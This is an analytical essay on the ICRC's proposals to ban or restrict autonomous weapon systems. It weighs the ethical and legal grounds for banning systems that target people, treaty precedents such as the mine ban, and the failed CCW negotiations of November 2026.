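Under the ICRC's proposal, an AWS could strike an armoured personnel carrier carrying ten soldiers along an empty road, as long as the user kept to the restrictions, because the vehicle is a military objective by nature. It could not target the same soldiers if they got out and walked. Nobody would have chosen these ten people in either case, and the strike on the vehicle might well kill more of them than an attack on them on foot.

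This was deliberate. Maurer mentioned tanks as an acceptable type of target in his speech, and the ICRC later listed tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. It had already noted in 2018 that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft. A footnote to the 2021 background paper quotes Boulanin and colleagues' remark that the ethical concerns could also arise with "inhabited military targets".

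In the main text, the ICRC writes that its ethical concerns apply to all AWS that endanger people and are "most acute" for those that target people directly. It contrasts these with AWS that target "unmanned military objects such as missiles". It does not say how acute its concerns are for AWS that target tanks with crews, which fall between the two.

A difference of degree can in principle justify banning one thing and only restricting another. Drivers become more dangerous gradually as they drink, for example, and the law still sets an alcohol limit. But the concern should be noticeably weaker on the permitted side of the line, or the line should at least be convenient. If the concern is dignity, it is hard to see why it would be weaker for the ten soldiers in the vehicle. The ICRC objects that an anti-personnel AWS reduces a human life to sensor data. An AWS that recognises the shape of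 a vehicle has no data about the soldiers at all, and one could just as well say that this shows more disregard for them.

A better moral defence, which the ICRC does not offer, depends on the purpose of the attack. An empty tank is usually still worth destroying, because someone could drive it into battle tomorrow. If a strike would make sense with nobody inside, the user is aiming at the machine, and the deaths of the crew are a consequence. With a soldier on foot, there is no machine to aim at. This test also rules out classifying an AWS that homes in on rifles as anti-materiel, as a manufacturer might try to do because a rifle is an enemy weapon. Nobody would send a munition after a rifle lying in a field, so the target is the person holding it.

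The test only partly resolves the difficulty. Trained pilots are often harder to replace than their aircraft, and an air force may want to kill them at least as much as it wants to destroy the aircraft. Whatever the attack's purpose, the crew also die without anyone having decided on that particular attack. But the user can give a better reason for striking a vehicle than for striking a person, because an enemy tank is dangerous whoever drives it and whatever they are thinking, while a man with a rifle may be about to throw it away. So the concern about moral responsibility seems somewhat weaker for crewed vehicles, even if the concern about dignity is not.

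The practical reasons for the line are stronger:

- Armies already use some AWS against warships, radars and tanks. A treaty that banned these would ask states to give up weapons they own, and fewer would join.
- Military vehicles and vessels are easier to tell from civilian ones than soldiers are from civilians. The ICRC observes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of a particular type of military submarine.
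- Almost any weapon that destroys objects can endanger people, so a ban on all AWS that do so would include nearly everything, and states would spend years arguing about exceptions.

These reasons do not depend on dignity. They explain why states might reasonably ban one group of AWS and restrict the other, but they do not show that the soldiers in the vehicle have a weaker complaint. To extend its ethical concerns to them, the ICRC could ask for tighter restrictions when people are inside the target, such as requiring a person to approve each strike. The 2018 report allowed for this when it suggested that ethics might limit anti-materiel AWS according to the risk to human life. But the restriction on types of target in the 2021 recommendations does not distinguish between an incoming missile and a warship with 200 sailors.

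People who want few rules have also favoured distinguishing between attacks on people and attacks on objects. Article 36 describes a German army paper from October 2019 that raised particular concerns about AWS intended for use against people, excluded weapons aimed at tanks, aircraft and ships, and suggested that banning the anti-personnel weapons would be enough. Article 36 also wanted that ban but did not think it was enough, because many of the objections apply equally to attacks on objects. It thought attacks on objects might be justifiable in limited circumstances, but nobody had yet defined them.

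### The mine ban as a precedent

The ICRC cites the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines as a precedent for excluding AWS "triggered by persons". The comparison is close because the convention bans mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not mines designed for vehicles, although these kill the people inside. So most states have already accepted this distinction for one simple kind of AWS, and the ICRC wants to extend it to the rest.

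States drew a similar line in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to the ICRC, the convention does not ban a weapon if, among other conditions, it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which can detect and engage a single target "object" and destroy or deactivate itself if it fails. Legal commentators take "object" to mean vehicles and equipment. Sensor-fused munitions of this kind also meet the ICRC's definition of an AWS, so states that were banning a weapon on humanitarian grounds deliberately allowed autonomous attacks on vehicles.

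The ICRC can also point to the history of mines in reply to proposals to restrict anti-personnel AWS instead of banning them. States first restricted mines in a 1980 CCW protocol, then tightened it in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could stay active. A large majority of states still found this insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them a year later, including models that deactivate themselves.

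The mine ban is a weaker precedent for the ethical argument. States banned these mines because of the harm they had done to civilians, not because nobody had chosen the victims. An AWS with good sensors might tell a soldier from a child, and one that switches itself off after ten minutes would not kill anyone decades later.

The ICRC lists other weapons that the law treats differently when used against people rather than objects, such as bullets that explode inside the body and lasers that blind. These rules protect even soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill, which is closer to the dignity argument. An explosive shell may lawfully kill a soldier inside a truck, though nobody may fire an exploding bullet at him on foot. But the law bans using such bullets against people because they cause suffering with no military purpose. An ordinary bullet is enough to stop a man, while a vehicle may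 need an explosion to stop it. The ICRC has not tried to show that armies similarly need autonomy against vehicles but not against people.

The precedent also helps answer the complaint that nobody has evidence of harm from AWS. In a later statement to the CCW, *Autonomous weapons: The ICRC remains confident that states will adopt new rules*, the ICRC replied that mines belong to a long-known group of "victim-activated weapons" whose danger to civilians is well documented. This is fair evidence that weapons become dangerous when their users cannot predict or control them. It is weaker evidence about an AWS that someone supervises for a few minutes, as a government that builds such weapons will point out.

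The mine ban shows how much a treaty can achieve without the largest armies joining it. The ICRC points to a vast fall in the number of mine victims since 1997, but acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the convention. Their decision suggests that states will abandon such a ban if they feel threatened and think the weapon would help, though that does not make the ban a bad one.

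### Whether armies have kept to objects

The ICRC also argued in 2021 that a ban would match what armies already did. It wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody was using anti-personnel autonomous weapons other than mines. Mines are a large exception, because they have killed and maimed enormous numbers of people. The claim is therefore only that armies had not gone back to killing people this way with newer technology.

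A UN report had already cast some doubt on it. In March 2021 the Panel of Experts on Libya reported that, a year earlier, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar and their supply convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published a week after Maurer's speech, quotes the panel's account of the attacks.

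The passage does not establish that this was the first autonomous attack on human beings, though newspapers and campaigners have often cited it as such. The panel wrote "drones or" autonomous weapons, without saying which carried out any given attack, and "remotely engaged" could mean that an operator was in control. The panel described what the weapons could do without a data link, but did not say whether they were operating without one that day. Some of the targets were also convoys of vehicles. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) quoted the same report as a reason for urgency, and noted that loitering munitions are configured to let an operator watch and intervene.

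In October 2025 the ICRC cited the Libya report in a footnote on military trends, but still wrote that armies currently use AWS against objects "rather than persons". Al-Monitor reported that there was no confirmed case of their use against people as of August 2026, so the ICRC's claim still stood in late 2026, as far as anyone outside the armed forces could tell.

The current practice of having operators choose targets is a weak foundation for a treaty, because an army could end it quickly without buying anything or telling anyone. The ICRC itself warned that many remote-controlled weapons could already find and select targets, and that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let them fire on their own. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change, since a drone leaves the same wreckage whether it or its operator chose the target, and armies have little reason to disclose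 which it was.

Armies' reasons for holding back are also unclear. In 2018 the ICRC mentioned legal considerations and technical limitations alongside ethics. If the main reason was that sensors could not identify soldiers reliably, armies may stop holding back once the sensors improve. Their current restraint would then be weaker evidence of shared moral beliefs, but the case for acting early would be stronger. The ICRC observes that the most successful bans, on blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets, came before armies had fielded the weapons, so no army had to give up a weapon it was already using.

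### Reactions to the position

Campaigners were pleased, but some overstated the ICRC's position. Human Rights Watch announced that the ICRC was calling on governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons", although the ICRC had proposed to restrict most AWS and ban only those that are unpredictable or target people. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that states had adopted no arms treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's support and participation, which helps to explain why the ICRC's endorsement mattered so much to campaigners.

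Article 36 cared most about the structure of the ICRC's 2021 position, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. It saw the same structure in proposals from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and in an opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee. It wrote that people in this debate had for years started from different definitions and talked past each other. With a shared structure, they might see that they agreed on more than they had thought.

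Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reported two analysts' reactions. Frank Sauer, of the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC's position had greatly affected the negotiations on blinding lasers and mines. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, thought that many states would take their cues from the ICRC. He called its approach nuanced, saying it drew on both the campaigners and the American government. He expected the debate to turn to what the terms meant, such as which weapons count as unpredictable and what kind of human involvement a treaty should require.

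Defense One also quoted remarks made four months earlier by General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, that show the resistance the ICRC faced. Murray doubted that any human could keep up with a swarm of attacking drones, and wanted a discussion of how much human involvement non-lethal decisions needed. He was talking about defence against drones, where the ICRC is most willing to accept autonomy. Deciding how much autonomy to allow is harder for an army when soldiers advance behind the swarm.

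Lawyers who doubted the need for new rules had mostly made their case before the ICRC's proposal. Schmitt and Thurnher's view that existing law leaves few gaps implies that an AWS that cannot tell who is surrendering is already illegal wherever someone might surrender. A ban on targeting people would then forbid only attacks that would otherwise be lawful. Supporters of the ban can reply on legal grounds that a clear rule is easier to follow and that states disagree about what the existing rules require, but this is only a partial answer. A full answer has to be ethical, because only an ethical objection applies to a lawful attack on a lawful target.

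Some military law specialists accept part of the ICRC's reasoning but not its conclusion. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC quotes Hitoshi Nasu, who wrote on a law blog run from the US military academy at West Point that deploying lethal AWS "without appropriate capabilities" to identify and spare victims of war would contradict the rule against denying quarter. This supports the ICRC's concern about wounded and surrendering soldiers. But engineers might one day build weapons with these capabilities, and a lawyer who reasons this way would ask for tests of the weapon before asking for a ban.

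Governments remained divided. Human Rights Watch reported that dozens of countries supported negotiations, while Russia and the United States called regulation "premature". More than five years later, ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had not led to negotiations. On 3 December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, called on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel AWS.

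## How far the ICRC has relied on ethics rather than law

In 2021 the ICRC gave an ethical and a legal ground for banning AWS that target people, without saying whether either was enough on its own. Since then it has relied on the two grounds very unevenly, and its choice seems to depend on whom it is trying to persuade.

### Three degrees of reliance

Ethics can play three roles in the ICRC's case. It is an independent ground for a demand if the demand would still apply to a weapon that fully complied with the law. It is a joint ground if the ICRC gives ethical and legal reasons for the same demand and treats them as supporting each other. It is rhetoric if the ICRC makes a demand in ethical language but its actual reasons are all legal or practical.

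One way to tell how far an ICRC document relies on ethics is to remove parts of its argument and see what is left. Ethics is an independent ground if the ICRC still has a reason it treats as sufficient once all the legal claims are removed. If removing the ethical claims doesn't weaken the argument, they were rhetoric. They may still be sincere and persuasive, but in that case a government that can answer the legal reasons has answered the whole argument.

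### What the ICRC argued, and to whom

The ICRC relied on ethics independently of law most clearly in its 2018 report. It asked whether ethics requires human control "irrespective of compliance with international law", and its concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity would apply even to a weapon whose use was always lawful. Its April 2015 statement to the CCW experts had combined ethical and legal arguments, expressing "deep discomfort" with weapons that put the use of force beyond human control and doubts about whether they could comply with IHL.

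In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argued almost entirely from law. It listed five subjects that it would not cover:

- accountability for harm and violations;
- ethical concerns;
- the Martens Clause;
- the use of AWS in law enforcement, and limits from human rights law;
- proliferation.

The ICRC added that states must address the ethical concerns "in addition to satisfying legal requirements". So it still believed a lawful weapon could be wrong, but it drew no conclusion from that belief. Its discussion of AWS that target people included one sentence on ethics and a footnote to the 2018 and 2021 texts. It recommended banning these weapons because of the rules on distinction, surrender and quarter.

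The ICRC added a summary to the updated version of March 2026, warning that without clear limits future practice could undermine "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Those words come from the Martens Clause, which the same paper puts outside its scope. The phrase is rhetorical, since every recommendation would have the same support without it.

The ICRC's joint appeals with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, are very different. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported that in the October 2023 appeal, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross. They said international law should prohibit machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". Here the appeal bases a legal demand directly on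 a moral claim, without an argument about surrender or civilians. A copy of the report, Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes their demand for limits on all other AWS to ensure compliance with law and "ethical acceptability", which treats the two as separate conditions. But the appeal also listed humanitarian, legal and security concerns, so ethics was one ground among several.

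Guterres and Spoljaric repeated the moral claim on 25 August 2026 but relied on it less. In the text published by the ICRC, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", but the rest of the appeal is mostly about harm to civilians, technology outrunning regulation, and the erosion of IHL. They asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without naming the targeting of people as something to prohibit. They also raised a concern about legal accountability, that it would become harder to establish who was responsible for errors and breaches. They did not repeat the 2018 concern that nobody could give a good reason for a particular death.

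Three days later the ICRC submitted a paper to the CCW's expert group, which was finishing its report to the Review Conference. The group's draft contained no ban on targeting people. In the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the organisation proposed wording for one. States would prohibit, "in all circumstances", the development and use of AWS triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The first part borrows its trigger words from the ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC gave three reasons:

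- In realistic combat, using AWS against people would carry a significant risk of violating IHL, including the rules that protect the wounded and those who surrender.
- Police and security forces might use the weapons too, and human rights law allows them to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort.
- States and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse the weapons, including for crime and terrorism.

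Ethics appears once, in the phrase "humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns". The ICRC referred readers to its position paper for details of its additional proposals, but that paper leaves out the ethical concerns. At the end, the ICRC quoted the joint appeal, choosing a passage about future generations and proliferation instead of the one about a moral red line.

Two shorter texts rely on ethics to a moderate degree. About eighteen months after the 2023 appeal, the ICRC told states that autonomous weapons raised "fundamental ethical and human rights concerns" and that the task went beyond clarifying and developing international humanitarian law. ICRC (2025), a paper for the 2025 meeting of CCW parties, lists "fundamental ethical concerns for humanity" last, after risks for civilians and challenges for compliance with the law.

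| Document | Audience | Ethical ground | Legal or practical ground | Request | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 statement | CCW experts | "Deep discomfort" | Doubts about compliance with IHL | Limits on autonomy | Joint |
| April 2018 report | States and the wider debate | Agency, responsibility, dignity | Set aside | Limits, form left open | Independent |
| May 2021 position | States | "Safeguard humanity" | Protection of civilians and people *hors de combat* | Binding bans and restrictions | Joint |
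| October 2023 appeal | World leaders | A moral line | IHL, humanitarian risk, security | A treaty by 2026 | Joint |
| October 2025 position paper | Governments and their lawyers | Outside its scope | IHL | Binding bans and restrictions | Rhetoric at most |
| 2025 paper for CCW parties | Diplomats | One item in a list | Risk to civilians, IHL | Negotiations in 2026 | Rhetoric |
| June 2026 advocacy paper | CCW states | Machines making life-and-death decisions | Risk of violating IHL | A new CCW protocol | Rhetoric |
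| 25 August 2026 appeal | States and the public | "Moral red line" | Harm to civilians, IHL, accountability | Negotiations now | Between joint and rhetoric |
| 28 August 2026 working paper | CCW experts | One mention | IHL, human rights law, proliferation | Two new treaty provisions | Rhetoric |
| November 2026 statements | CCW parties, then the Security Council | Human control | Human control | Binding rules | Either |

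Some of these judgements are debatable, particularly the one about the June 2026 advocacy paper. There the ICRC named an "ethical dilemma" as one of three kinds of concern, after humanitarian risks and legal challenges. But it used a legal test, rather than this dilemma, to define the weapons states should ban. They are those that pose "an unacceptable risk of violating IHL", and the ICRC counted AWS that target people among them.

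The ICRC's reliance on ethics has varied more with its audience than over time. In the last week of August 2026, it spoke to the world of a moral red line while speaking to the negotiators of human rights law. Its approach has also changed over time. The ICRC has not used ethics as an independent ground in any of these documents since 2018, and neither "dignity" nor "public conscience" appears in the June advocacy paper, the August appeal or the August working paper.

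### If a machine could recognise surrender

The difference between the two kinds of argument would matter most if the technology improved so much that an AWS could reliably tell civilians from soldiers, and soldiers who are still fighting from those who are wounded or surrendering.

The ICRC's main legal argument for the ban would then fail, and might even count against the ban. Suppose 50 enemy soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. Soldiers who recognise 90% of them may fire at five people whom the law protects, while a machine that recognises 98% may fire at one. These figures are invented, but they show the danger of basing a ban on the risk of violations. A government with good test results could say that it was using AWS because it took the ICRC's concern seriously. The argument about denying quarter would fail too, since the machine would spare anyone who surrendered.

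Some legal arguments would still apply if machines became better at recognition. One is the ICRC's disputed view that the law reserves judgements of lawfulness for people. Another is proportionality, because even a perfect count of bystanders does not determine how many deaths would be excessive. But proportionality is also a problem for AWS aimed at vehicles, which the ICRC would restrict but not prohibit.

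The argument from human rights law would hold up better, because recognising that a suspect has not surrendered does not show that the police have to shoot him. But this argument only supports keeping autonomous weapons away from the police. To justify a ban on the battlefield, the ICRC has to add that police would end up using weapons built for war, which is a plausible prediction about what governments would do, but still a prediction.

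Better recognition software could increase the danger of misuse. Software that can tell a wounded man from a healthy one can probably also pick out people by age, sex or dress, and someone who wanted to massacre prisoners could reverse the instruction to spare them. The argument from proliferation is therefore the most robust of the three in the August 2026 paper. It concerns harm rather than dignity or law in a strict sense, and the answer to it depends on how easily people could get or build such weapons anyway.

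The arguments from dignity and mercy would be just as strong, because both concern soldiers whom the law allows the enemy to kill. But the argument about moral responsibility would be weaker, because the user of such a weapon could say in advance that it would fire only at enemies who were still fighting, and this general reason would nearly always be true of the person who died.

The treaty wording that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 fits the ethical arguments better than the legal one. It would prohibit "in all circumstances" AWS that target people, even a weapon that reliably spares the wounded. The ICRC defended this rule by citing a "significant risk" of violations, but that risk justifies an absolute ban only if it is permanent or if exceptions would be impossible to police. An ethical objection to the way these weapons kill would justify the ban without either condition, if one accepts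 the objection.

In 2025 the ICRC wrote that an AWS "is unable to reliably interpret context or resolve ambiguous gestures". It cited no tests. Its footnote refers to a 2015 law journal article by Robert Sparrow, which is poor evidence of what software can do more than ten years later. The ICRC may still be right. A useful test would use the weapon's own sensors, at night and in smoke, on partly hidden people, and would measure how often the weapon fired at someone it should have spared.

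Software could probably recognize plain signs of surrender such as raised hands, but if soldiers learned that a weapon never fires at people with raised hands, some would raise theirs to get past it. Pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime, but a soldier under fire from a machine might still try it, and the weapon's owner would then be tempted to make it hold fire less readily. The weapon would therefore work less well after a month at the front than it did on a test range.

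The ICRC gave a different reason for doubt in June 2026. It wrote that promoters of new weapons often claim they will be more precise and humane, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is stronger evidence about what armies do with precise weapons than about recognition, because a commander who accepts heavy civilian losses will cause them with accurate weapons too. The supposition is realistic enough that the ICRC's case should not depend entirely on it being false.

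### Why the legal case came first

The ICRC has not explained why its use of ethics varies so much, so what follows is inferred from its role and its texts.

The ICRC's mandate is the simplest explanation for leaving ethics out of the 2025 paper, although the working paper of August 2026 complicates that explanation. States asked the ICRC to look after IHL, and a paper about how IHL applies to AWS will naturally leave some subjects out. The 2025 paper left out four others besides ethics, so the ICRC was not singling ethics out. But the 2026 paper went beyond IHL. It brought back two of the five subjects, law enforcement and proliferation, and based two of its three reasons on them. It didn't bring back ethics or the Martens Clause.

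The ICRC may also have thought it had said enough about ethics in its 2018 and 2021 texts. It cited them, and did not need to repeat their arguments each time. This probably explains some of its silence on ethics, but it is less convincing for the working paper, which repeated an argument about surrendering soldiers that the ICRC had published less than a year earlier.

Neutrality could be part of the reason. The ICRC needs both sides in a war to let it visit prisoners and reach the wounded. It can tell a government that a weapon would break rules the government has accepted without seeming to judge the government's morals. Calling the weapon an affront to humanity is riskier, especially when only one side has it. The moral language is strongest in the joint appeals, which the ICRC made with the UN Secretary-General and addressed to all states at once. However, neutrality did not stop the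 ICRC from calling gas barbaric in 1918, when armies were using it.

The CCW's rules are probably more important. One state can block a decision there, so the ICRC has to write for the least willing government. That government may not care about dignity, but it has accepted the duty to spare the wounded, and it is awkward to argue against a proposal presented only as a way to make that duty effective. The weakness of the tactic is that the ICRC's proposal plainly does more, and a government that opposes new rules will notice. The ICRC told the experts that it wanted a text that "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL".

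A related explanation is that states are more comfortable with law, but there is some evidence against it. In a footnote to its position paper, the ICRC lists working papers from 2022 that bear on the significance of ethical concerns in regulating AWS. Their sponsors include groups led by Argentina and Australia, the Non-Aligned Movement, and China. Governments are therefore willing to mention ethics, but they may not accept it as the reason for a ban, since giving up a useful weapon might be a much greater sacrifice than expressing a general concern.

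The mandate best explains the position paper, and the need for consensus best explains the working paper. Both reasons would have applied in 2018, but the ICRC published a whole report on ethics that year. It was not yet proposing treaty language, and it could explore an argument without needing anyone to agree to it.

### Whether the ICRC should lead with dignity

Some critics of the legal approach would put the ethical argument first. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to lead with dignity, but their advice applies with more force to the ICRC, because governments keep its papers and quote them back. If the ICRC spends years explaining that AWS must not target people because the weapons cannot recognise surrender, it will struggle to explain later why it still objects to one that can. It would appear to have changed its reasons to save its conclusion, even though it published the ethical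 reasons first.

Putting the dignity argument first would also be more candid. A reader of the August working paper could easily miss that the ICRC had ever been concerned about enemy soldiers who are still fighting.

The ICRC has good reasons to be cautious about relying on ethics, however. Its authority comes from its legal mandate and from what its staff see in wars. In her statement *UN Security Council*, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the Council that she was drawing on 160 years of experience on the battlefield, where delegates had seen the results of new weapons first-hand. That experience is very useful for judging what mines do to farmers, but much less so for judging whether an AWS that kills a soldier instantly wrongs him in a way that a shell would not. Philosophers who have spent years on that question disagree, and governments have no particular reason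 to defer to the ICRC about it. If the ICRC made dignity its main argument, governments might start to treat its legal opinions as campaigning too.

The ICRC has also had some trouble keeping its ethical and legal cases consistent. In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC wrote that the decision to launch an AWS, "and to carry out the attack, is always made by a human". It needed to say this because the law binds people and a commander must not be able to blame the machine. But in June 2026 the ICRC described the ethical problem as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Heller, who argues that a human always decides to kill, could quote the legal paper in support.

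The 2018 report's distinction between activating a weapon and deciding on a specific attack can reconcile the two statements. The later papers mostly omit this distinction, so a reader finds one paper in which a human always decides and another in which a machine in effect decides. The ICRC has made this problem worse by leaving the ethical argument out of the technical papers, where it could have explained how the two statements fit together.

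The worry about authority is not a reason for the ICRC to keep quiet about ethics. Its mandate includes preparing the development of the law, and nobody can argue for a new rule from existing rules alone. The ICRC can also appeal to the harm that people would suffer, as it did with mines, or to the wrongness of a way of killing. It knows more about harm, which is a fair reason to put the legal and humanitarian arguments first, but not to leave the ethical one out. The working paper could have added a fourth reason in two sentences, saying that the ICRC would object even to an AWS that never hit a protected person. Governments that found this unconvincing would still have had to answer the other three.

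The ICRC has never said outright that ethics alone would justify its proposed ban, and it would have to be sure it believes this before saying so. If it thinks ethics only adds weight to the legal argument, its recent papers describe its view almost accurately, and it should be prepared to reconsider the ban if machines become good enough.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's draft of July 2026 partly met the ICRC's demands. It would have prohibited AWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it set out detailed measures for human judgement and control. But it did not ban the use of AWS to target people, and it dropped a rule in earlier versions that restricted AWS to military objectives by nature. The ICRC said that these two gaps significantly undermined the draft, but still called it "a strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations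 and asked states to add both rules. So it was prepared to start negotiating from a text without the ban on targeting people, the one rule for which it had given ethics as a leading ground, presumably hoping to win it later.

Support for negotiations was broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, had proposed negotiating for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Seven countries had suggested a faster timetable of 25 days, with a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the conference, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

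None of this was enough under the consensus rule. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the week closely. According to his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia held up the agenda on the Monday, and by Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. Delegates also argued about what an agreement would be for. One version said it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

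That dispute matters for the ICRC's ethical case because an agreement that only codifies IHL cannot forbid attacks that IHL allows. A government that accepts only clarifications of IHL therefore rules out the part of the ban that rests on ethics alone.

The text became weaker through Friday night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with a "presumption" of becoming a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, states were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". Both were gone by half past three. On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. States could still make it a protocol at a later meeting, but any one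 of them could block this.

Better arguments about dignity would probably not have changed this result, since Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The conference still weakens the practical case for leaving ethics out. The ICRC may have kept to legal reasons so that reluctant governments could accept its proposals, but those governments refused anyway.

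The ICRC's own statements that month were mostly about human control. On 12 November it published its president's call for states to ensure that warfare "is not handed over to machines". It issued its call for meaningful human control on the 18th, during the conference. When the talks failed, it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On 24 November Spoljaric spoke at a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. In the title of the speech, the ICRC declared that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". At the same debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

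The phrase "human control" is useful to the ICRC because both lawyers and philosophers can accept it. But a treaty would have to settle whether it means control over a weapon's effects or a human decision about who dies.

Løvold concluded that states wanting to protect people from these weapons would now have to act outside the CCW. States adopted the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, without the agreement of the largest military powers. In such talks the ICRC would be addressing states that already wanted a treaty, so it would no longer need to write for the least willing government. Those states would have to decide how far the treaty should go, including whether it should protect soldiers whom their enemies may lawfully kill.
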